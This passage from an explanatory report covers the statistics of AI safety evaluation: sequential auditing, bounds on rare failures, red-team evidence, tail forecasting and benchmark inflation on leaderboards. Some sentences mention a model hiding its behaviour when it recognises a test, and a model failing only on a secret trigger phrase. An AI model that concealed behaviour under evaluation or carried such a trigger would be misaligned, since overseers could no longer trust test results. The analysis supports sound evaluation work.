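The two hypotheses can't both be true, because no strategy can find a failure mode that doesn't exist. An evaluator can therefore run both tests at the 5% level without a correction, as in an equivalence test. But both hypotheses can be false if the system has a failure mode and the auditor misses it.

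Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that this gap closes if the auditor's strategy is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the strategy eventually settles on subgroups below the threshold. Exactly one of the two hypotheses is then true in the limit as m grows, so passing the audit means that no failure mode exists.

They also prove that no valid statistical test can usefully reject the auditor's null hypothesis before test m, because the auditor could still find a failure mode on the next attempt, whatever the earlier results. A system can therefore fail the audit at any time but can't pass before test m.

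Each test is a bet. The auditor picks a subgroup, guesses the model's accuracy on it, and then draws a random request from it. If the guess is 60%, a failure multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67 and a success multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. When the null hypothesis for a model is true, the model is at least 85% accurate on every subgroup the auditor is allowed to choose, so no bet favours the auditor. The auditor can therefore use earlier results to choose the next subgroup without raising the false positive rate.

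### Conclusions from 20 observations

The first experiment used 448 science questions from GPQA and simulated whether a system answered them correctly. In some versions, accuracy was low on chemistry questions, especially advanced ones. The adaptive auditor had no subject labels. It used a small neural network to predict which questions the system would get wrong, retrained the network after every result, and focused on the questions with the lowest predicted accuracy. It explored more widely when it found no suspicious group.

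The adaptive auditor detected the failure mode far more often than auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan. The best method also updated its estimate of the accuracy as results came in, and reserved part of its betting budget in case the search took a while.

The fastest results, after only 15 to 25 observations, came from an auditor that knew from the start where the failure mode was. These numbers are plausible. If accuracy on the subgroup is 60% and the auditor guesses this correctly, the money typically reaches $20 in fewer than 20 observations. If accuracy is 80%, only 5 points below the threshold, it typically takes more than 300. So 20 observations can confirm a severe failure in a known location, but an auditor that has to search for the failure will usually need more.

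The second experiment used real outputs from a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human experts had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, and the system agreed with them 88% of the time overall but only 58% in the worst category. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The search was fairly easy, though, because 11 of the 28 categories were below the threshold.

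### Weak auditors, small groups and dependent results

A weak auditor can pass a bad system quickly. Suppose a system fails on every request in a subgroup that makes up 5% of requests, and on no others. An auditor who draws requests at random will see 95% accuracy, well above the 85% threshold. The betting calculation implies that this auditor will reject the auditor's null hypothesis about 60 tests after test m. With m set to 40, as in the main experiments, the system passes after about 100 tests. The statistics are correct, because this strategy would never find the failure mode.

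The experiments showed the same effect. Auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a failure mode, while stronger auditors needed more observations to pass a good system, so a developer who wants a quick pass has a reason to hire a weak auditor. Asymptotic consistency offers little protection in an audit of 100 tests, because it describes what happens with unlimited tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues advise against claiming general robustness when the auditor is weak. Testing the auditor on systems with planted failures would provide some evidence of its strength.

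The minimum subgroup size also allows a system with serious failures to pass. Suppose a system fails only on a group that makes up 0.5% of requests, but fails on every request in that group. Every 5% subgroup then has an accuracy of at least 90%, so the model's null hypothesis is true and the system should pass. With a million requests a day, it would still fail 5,000 times a day. A group making up 1% of requests would make the null hypothesis false, because a 5% subgroup containing it would have an accuracy of only 80%.

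The definition is also stricter than it sounds, because a subgroup can be any set of requests, including one assembled from the system's failures. A system that consistently fails on 1% of requests therefore has a failure mode even if those requests have nothing in common. The claim would be more useful if it covered only groups that someone can describe in advance, such as topics or types of user.

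The auditor must also draw at random from a large enough subgroup. In the first experiment, though, the auditor usually picked the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy, according to the paper's appendix. A system can meet the threshold in every 5% subgroup and still do badly on a few questions, so the 5% limit on false positives doesn't strictly apply to this procedure. This problem could not show up in the simulation, because the robust system had an accuracy of at least 85% on every question.

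Dependent results can invalidate the guarantee. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues assume that scores are independent given the requests. Suppose an evaluator using Wald's bets tests every request in two phrasings, and the system fails on both phrasings of 1% of the requests. A failing pair multiplies the money by 25 and a clean pair by 0.92. The average multiplier is 0.01 × 25 + 0.99 × 0.92 = 1.16, so the gambler gains 16% per pair on average even though the failure rate is only 1%. Ville's inequality no longer applies, and the test will reject acceptable systems too often.

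The remedy is to bet once per independent group, for example on the average score over all phrasings of a request. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how vision-language models read financial charts, bets on scores for whole episodes. It notes that shuffling the order of the results doesn't remove the dependence within an episode. Dependence between models that answer the same items is less of a problem, because an average of e-processes on the same items is still an e-process however strongly they depend on each other. Khosravi and Huo use such an average to combine the e-processes for different pairs of models.

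## Rare failures and what a clean result shows

A safety evaluation of a well-behaved system may find no failures, but the true failure rate can still be high enough to matter once millions of people use the system.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p, the evaluator looks for the failure rate that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

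(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials without a failure, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this *rule of three* in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as they have more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, the rule gives 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%.

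Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no failures gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. These figures assume independent trials, and a benchmark with many phrasings of the same request has fewer independent trials than prompts.

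If the system receives a million requests of the tested kind every day, a rate of 0.57% means 5,700 failures a day. To rule out an average of more than one failure a day, the evaluator would need three million clean trials.

The limit is more pessimistic than a best guess. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before testing, the expected rate after 520 clean trials is 1/522, or 0.19%, which is a third of the limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper limits may backfire when someone uses them in further predictions or decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits.

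Suppose a system passes 300 trials in each of ten equally common categories of request. The upper limit on the failure rate is 1% in each category, so the average of the ten limits is also 1%. But the 3,000 trials together give an upper limit of 0.1% on the overall failure rate. An evaluator who wants the overall rate should therefore pool the trials before calculating the limit.

### Bad systems that pass and good systems that fail

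The expression (1 − p)ⁿ also gives the probability of false certification when the evaluator passes any system with a clean result. These are the chances of a clean result for different true failure rates:

| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
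| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

If the acceptable limit is 0.05%, a system with twice that failure rate will get through a 520-prompt test without a failure 59% of the time. The share of passing systems that exceed the limit is a different figure, because it also depends on how many such systems take the test. If 10% of candidates have a failure rate of 0.1% and the rest never fail, about 6% of those that pass exceed the limit.

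Requiring a clean result can also reject good systems. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 0.1% and the evaluator runs 2,995 trials. A system with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, will fail at least once 26% of the time. If the evaluator instead runs about 4,740 trials and allows one failure, the risk of certifying a system at the limit is still 5%, but the good system is rejected only 8% of the time. The evaluator has to choose this rule before the test, because extending the test only after a failure appears would give a bad system a second chance to pass.

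### How much a clean result should change a belief

In July 2026, Bandana Kaur's preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* used the same arithmetic to ask how strong the evidence from a clean result is. It compares two hypotheses, that the system has an unacceptable failure rate p, or that it has an acceptable rate of half that. As in Wald's test, the evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result at the worse rate divided by its probability at the better one. For n clean trials it is

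[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds of the worse rate by this ratio gives the new odds. With 520 trials and a p of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the worse one from 50% to only 44%.

If one trial out of n fails, the ratio is 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹, because that failure is twice as likely at the worse rate. The table shows what each result does to the odds of the worse rate after 520 trials:

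| Worse rate | Better rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | divided by 13.7 | divided by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | divided by 3.7 | divided by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | divided by 1.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.9 |

One failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the worse rate is below about 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 trials, and weaker evidence above that. When the worse rate is 1%, both results favour the better rate, as the first row shows. A system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 trials, so even one failure is fewer than expected. Kaur stresses that the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure at this rate (measured on a logarithmic scale). Kaur also notes that the single failure favours the better rate, but readers could easily take the 1.4 to mean that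 the evidence for safety outweighs the evidence against it.

The comparison also assumes that a failure rate of half the bad rate is acceptable. If only a system that never fails is acceptable, a single verified failure shows that the system is unacceptable, however many trials were clean.

Kaur derives the strength of evidence needed from the costs of the two possible mistakes. The *loss ratio* L is the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Deployment has the lower expected cost when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/L. The likelihood ratio therefore has to be at most

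1 / (L × prior odds)

If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the two failure rates being compared are equally likely before testing, deployment is justified only when the clean result is at most 0.01 times as likely under the worse rate as under the better one. When the better rate is half the worse rate, this takes 915 clean trials for a worse rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

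The required number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the loss ratio, L. Raising L from 100 to 10,000 doubles the number of trials, whereas a failure that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as many. People who disagree about how bad an accident would be may therefore still roughly agree on how many trials to run. The prior odds can matter much more. With a loss ratio of 100, a developer who is already 99% sure that the system is safe needs almost no testing under this rule, so a regulator should set the prior odds as well as the loss ratio.

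### Is certification impossible for very rare failures?

Kaur also claims that no benchmark of feasible size can provide useful evidence of safety when failures are rare enough. If "useful" means at least halving the odds of the worse rate, the evaluator needs about 1.4/p clean trials. With a maximum of 100,000 trials, the evaluator can reach that number only for failure rates above about 1 in 72,000.

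Kaur's argument still holds if the worse rate is compared with a rate of zero, which is easier than telling two low rates apart. This change only halves the required sample, to 0.7/p, and moves the boundary to about 1 in 144,000.

The maximum of 100,000 trials is a weaker part of the argument because it is an assumption about budgets. A developer who can afford ten times as many trials can test for failures that are ten times rarer. Mathematically, the cost of testing rises in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so certification becomes very expensive at some point but is not impossible in principle.

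Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the failure rates are assumed. The preprint's audit of eight test suites uses only the size of each suite, so it doesn't measure how often any model fails on them. Two of the eight aren't designed to elicit harmful answers. One checks whether models refuse safe requests, and the other consists of multiple-choice questions about safety.

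### When a red team finds nothing

In *red-teaming*, people or programs try to make a system misbehave. A skilled red team can find failures that random prompts would almost never trigger, so if it finds none, that can be much stronger evidence than a clean result from random prompts.

Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it reports one in an acceptable system. It might do so because the grader makes a mistake, or because it counts trivial lapses as failures. After n independent searches without a finding, the likelihood ratio is

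[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one unsuccessful search divides the odds that the system is unsafe by 9. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts to do the same. If q₀ is 85% instead, one unsuccessful search divides the odds by only 1.5, and five divide them by less than 8. If the two probabilities are equal, an unsuccessful search provides no evidence. If a developer reports only that its red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems, readers therefore still need q₀ to judge how much an unsuccessful search shows.

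A trial here is a whole red-teaming campaign. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on earlier answers, has completed one trial. Counting the prompts as 100 trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. Kaur requires a repeat campaign to use a different person or random seed and carry over nothing from earlier campaigns.

Even that may not be enough for independence. Suppose a red team's methods always expose one half of unsafe systems, never expose the other half, and never produce a false finding. Five unsuccessful campaigns then divide the odds that a system is unsafe by only 2, because the first would already have exposed any system that these methods can expose. Treating the campaigns as independent would wrongly divide the odds by 2⁵, or 32. A second team with different methods therefore provides more evidence than another attempt by the same team.

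To estimate q₁, the evaluator needs a *positive control*, a system known to have the dangerous capability or behaviour. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

A few control runs give only a rough estimate of q₁. If the procedure succeeds in nine out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%. With a q₀ of 10%, one unsuccessful search on the new system could divide the odds by anything from about 2 to 50. The control also has to resemble the system under test, and the estimate of q₁ will be too high if the new system hides its behaviour when it recognises a test. Estimating q₀ is even harder, because it requires systems that the evaluator already knows to be acceptable.

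Even without a red team, a report can leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, giving an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the share of harmful responses is closer to what they would experience.

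### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced the problem of very rare failures long before language models. In civil aviation, a common requirement for critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't confirm failure rates this low.

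A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem. In one dataset, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first few bugs. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take 340,000 years on average, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before it.

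Their argument is about systems that process about ten inputs a second. They make an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for the first failure at the target rate falls to 1.3 years.

Language models are closer to this exception, because a developer can test thousands of copies in parallel. At an assumed cost of one cent per trial, three million clean trials would cost $30,000 and put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. A limit of one in a billion would cost $30 million. A large AI company could conceivably afford either.

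Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheaper computing makes very long tests possible, but the doubt then moves to the test environment and the method of deciding whether an output is correct. In three million trials, a grader that wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check. If it also misses half of the real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

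### A short test and strong prior beliefs

In their original paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini also argued that someone who starts with no opinion about a system, then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will get through the next 1,000 hours. More generally, after n clean trials, the chance that the next m will also be clean is about n/(n + m). After 520 clean responses, the chance of a million more without a failure is about 1 in 1,900.

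A person can reach a more confident conclusion by starting with stronger beliefs. In another of their examples, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. To conclude that the system meets this requirement, an observer must be almost convinced of it before the test begins, because the test adds little evidence.

Those beliefs need their own evidence, such as the developer's past record. If ten earlier products made in the same way all met the requirement, and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next will meet it is 11/12. This leaves about an 8% chance that it won't, which is far too high if the requirement is one failure in a billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but new AI models often have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

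In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini said that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. They rejected the common reading of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They also put more emphasis on doubts about the argument itself. Suppose a test supports a failure rate of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that its assumptions are wrong and the true rate is one in 10,000. The expected failure rate is then about one in a million, and further clean trials won't help if they rest on the same assumptions. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that in practice, expensive analyses claiming that accidents are sufficiently improbable often turn out to be wrong.

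### Forecasting from near misses

A clean result counts every acceptable answer equally, so measuring how close the system came to giving a harmful one can provide more information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. An automated judge found that Llama-3.1-8B's single most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Among 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, the judge found at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests.

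Some of that rise could come from judge errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 safe answers. The result still shows that one acceptable answer per prompt is weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to predict failures that haven't happened yet. Their method has four steps:

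1. For each test prompt, measure the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n prompts in deployment.

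The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, the distribution of these values approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale.

Suppose 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it is multiplied by the same two thirds with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failure, but could still forecast that someone will eventually find a prompt that elicits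 the failure about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the method used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability of the behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most experiments defined the behaviour as producing a specific sentence containing dangerous information, because the probability of that sentence can be calculated without sampling many answers.

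Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.) The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both the 72% and the average error are right, the forecasts outside the factor of 10 missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

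The Gumbel method did better at forecasting how often a prompt's elicitation probability would exceed a given threshold, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 6. The bell-curve method was off by 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude. The Gumbel method's average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude when forecasting the chance of at least one harmful answer if each deployment prompt gets a single response. It is accurate enough for a rough warning, but not for certifying that a failure rate is below a precise limit.

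The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they couldn't check this. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason for caution, which is that software often fails because of a specific, unexpected combination of events, with no gradual approach to failure. In many physical systems, by contrast, failures become more likely as some measurable stress increases, so engineers can learn from behaviour under moderate stress. Elicitation probabilities are something like a measure of stress for language models, and the experiments suggest that they work for some behaviours. But if a model misbehaves only in response to a secret phrase that occurs once in a million prompts, the ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts will probably give no sign of the problem.

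Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute, but a model can express the same information in many ways, and the evaluator has to sample many answers to include them all. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose harmful answers have a probability of 0.01% in the original model and 1% in the altered one. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about five will be harmful. If each counts as one hundredth of an answer, the estimate is 5 × 0.01/500, or 0.01%.

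The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, the method needs access to the model's internal workings, and it can badly underestimate the risk if the altered model rarely gives the kinds of harmful answers the original would give.

### From test prompts to real users

These estimates apply only to the source of prompts used in the test. If failures occur mostly on requests that are rare in the test but common in real use, a clean result sets no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. To set one, the evaluator needs an assumption that links the test to deployment, because more trials from the same source won't help.

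One such assumption is that no type of request is more than k times as common in deployment as in the test. The failure rate in deployment is then at most k times the rate on the test. If k is 10, a clean run on 520 randomly drawn prompts limits the deployment rate to 5.7% instead of 0.57%. Alternatively, the evaluator might assume that the test represents 98% of real requests well and leaves out the other 2%. The system could fail on all of those, so the limit rises to about 2.6%, and no number of clean trials could bring it below 2%.

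For publicly available safety benchmarks, any such assumption needs justification. Kaur compared the wording of prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark with that of 9,089 real user requests. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. The comparison is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because the real requests came mostly from ordinary use.

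A more direct approach is to test the system on realistic conversations, as OpenAI describes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing any data from real use, so they could not adjust the method to fit that data.

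The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of 11 cases, the simulation predicted the new frequency better than the earlier production data did. This is encouraging, but 11 cases are too few to rule out chance. Very rare failures remain a problem, because even a perfectly representative sample is subject to the rule of three.

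Methods designed for rare failures may not show how often those failures occur in deployment. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour, such as extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. Its method repeatedly keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme answers and explores variations of them. If it keeps the top tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1³, or one in 1,000. But a mathematical procedure generates the prompts from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

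Deliberate misuse makes the link harder to defend, because attackers adapt their prompts to the model and share the ones that work. They can also retry a prompt many times. One that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. For this kind of risk, the evaluator should estimate the chance that a specified attack procedure succeeds within a stated number of attempts, rather than the failure rate on past conversations.

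## Tests that developers select and train against

Developers often see a benchmark's items or scores while they are still building the system, and use them to decide what to build.

### How a score becomes inflated

*Contamination* means that a system's training data contain test items or their answers. Suppose 20% of the items have leaked, and the system solves 90% of those instead of the 50% it would otherwise solve. Its score is then 0.2 × 40 = 8 points too high. Using ten times as many items with the same share of leaks would narrow the confidence interval, but the score would still be 8 points too high.

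A developer can also test many versions of a system and report the highest score. The top-scoring version has usually benefited from luck as well as ability, so its score tends to be too high. This is called the *winner's curse*. Adding test items reduces this bias, but it narrows the confidence interval at the same rate, so the interval misses the true value just as often.

Finally, a developer can train on new material that imitates the test, such as multiple-choice questions in the same style. The model then improves more on the test than in the ability the test is supposed to measure. Adding test items in the same format does not remove this bias. This could easily happen in a safety evaluation if a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests worded as bluntly as benchmark prompts, but not requests worded the way real users would phrase them.

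### The best of 27 versions

Suppose 27 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the developer tests each on 500 items. Each score has a standard error of 2.24 points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version should score about 54.5%, which is 4.5 points above its true accuracy. The expected overestimate is 1.3 points with two versions and 5.6 with 100.

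These figures assume independent errors. If all the versions answer the same items and any two disagree on 15% of them, their scores have a correlation of 0.7. The shared errors cancel when the scores are compared, so the bias falls by almost half, to about 2.4 points.

If errors are independent, increasing the test from 500 to 5,000 items reduces the bias from 4.5 to 1.4 points. But at either size, the winner's ordinary 95% interval lies entirely above its true accuracy about half the time. Each of the 27 versions has a 2.5% chance of such an interval, so the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or 49.5%.

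Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer also tends to find a better model. If the versions' true accuracies varied as much as the errors do, the winner would score about 6.3 points above the average version, and half of that lead would be real. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the bias in the winner's estimate from *regret*, the loss compared with the best possible choice. With 27 identical versions, the regret is zero because every choice is equally good, but the winner's published score would still overstate its accuracy by 4.5 points on average.

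### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, where developers could test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they released. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

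They also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The site's operator, Arena, replied that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their intervals overlap. This is correct, but with that much noise, selecting the highest-scoring copy biases the score upward. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the better of two identical copies would score 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points.

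Arena estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which seems the right order of magnitude. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high.

Singh and colleagues use a simulation to claim much larger gains, but they report about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. More versions can't lower the expected maximum, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Arena objects that the result depends on the assumed spread of the simulated scores. To the extent that this spread reflects real differences in quality, the best version's higher score isn't inflated. Inflation of 10 to 20 points is easier to defend and still enough to change a model's rank.

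Votes cast after a model's release dilute the bias in its score. Arena promised that if more than 10 models were in private testing at once, it would mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. However, if Arena pools those with 2,000 votes from before the release, half the bias remains. Discarding the old votes would remove the bias immediately. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a developer can test at a time.

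Their paper also tests the effect of training on data from Chatbot Arena. They kept the total amount of training data fixed and raised Chatbot Arena's share from zero to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. Arena points out that ArenaHard doesn't use human votes, so the result may not carry over to its leaderboard. Whether the gain counts as inflation also depends on the estimand. The gain is a real improvement at answering prompts like ArenaHard's, but poor evidence of greater general ability.

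### Correcting for a search over prompts

Software can now try many prompts for the same model and keep the best one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for reporting the result of such a search:

1. Finish the search and fix a shortlist of prompts.
2. Randomly split a separate pool of items in two.
3. Use one half to give each prompt a weight, with higher weights for better scores.
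4. Score the prompts on the other half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new splits and average the results.

The experiments used 11 models and mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. In four sets of experiments, the best prompt's score on the whole pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value.

Most of this gap is probably not the winner's curse. The reference uses SIREN's weights, which barely favour the better prompts. A prompt with 40% accuracy gets only 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average, and the best prompt may really be better than that. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the plain winner and 0.24 for SIREN. The shortlists had only 6 or 10 prompts and the pools more than 1,000 items,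 so luck could have raised the winner's score only a little.

SIREN has an advantage when two prompts are nearly tied. In simulations, intervals based on picking a single winner in each split had coverage as low as 89.8%, while coverage for SIREN's intervals stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%. But a developer who plans to deploy the best prompt needs to know how well that prompt works, and the simplest way to find out is to test it on fresh items.

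### Learning a hidden test from its scores

Selection becomes more powerful when a developer uses each score to plan the next submission. Suppose a website hides the answers to 500 true-or-false questions and returns only the score. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can submit random lists of answers, reverse every list that scores below 50%, and take a majority vote on each question. Each list is then right on about 51.8% of these questions on average, and the vote combines these small advantages:

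| Random submissions | Best single list | Majority vote | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 100 | 56% | 64% | 50% |
| 400 | 57% | 76% | 50% |

When developers fix k submissions in advance and score them on n items, the largest error in the scores grows roughly as √(log k / n). If they instead adapt submissions to earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, as √(k/n).

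Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, limit what a leaderboard reveals. In terms of accuracy, their method works like this:

1. Choose a step size, such as 2 points, and display the best score so far.
2. Calculate the new submission's score on the hidden items.
3. If it beats the displayed score by more than the step, display the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, display the old score again.

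If the displayed score is 70%, a submission that scores 71.5% leaves it unchanged, while one that scores 72.9% raises it to 72%. The attacker in the example can no longer tell which random lists scored above 50%, so the majority vote has little useful information to combine.

The maximum error is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For k = 1,000 submissions and n = 500 items, this is about 30 points before any constant factor, which makes the guarantee useless at that size. The method may still work well in practice, and Blum and Hardt report good results on submissions from a real competition. Opening more accounts weakens the protection, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

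Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the *reusable holdout* for people who need answers to many different questions about their data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm that uses a practice set, which the developer can see, and a hidden set from the same population:

1. The developer asks for a result, such as the accuracy of a new version.
2. The software calculates it on both sets.
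3. If the two results differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the software returns the practice result.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden result with random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the hidden set gives no more answers.

A developer who hasn't overfitted the practice set therefore learns almost nothing about the hidden items. The noise limits how much any single hidden item can influence the answers, so later versions can't adapt closely to it. The required size of the hidden set grows only with the logarithm of the total number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget.

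### Does the ImageNet result carry over?

Reusing the same tests for years did much less damage in image recognition than it could have in theory. Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two popular collections of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The researchers attribute the fall to slightly harder images rather than to reuse, because gains in accuracy on the old test came with even larger gains on the new one.

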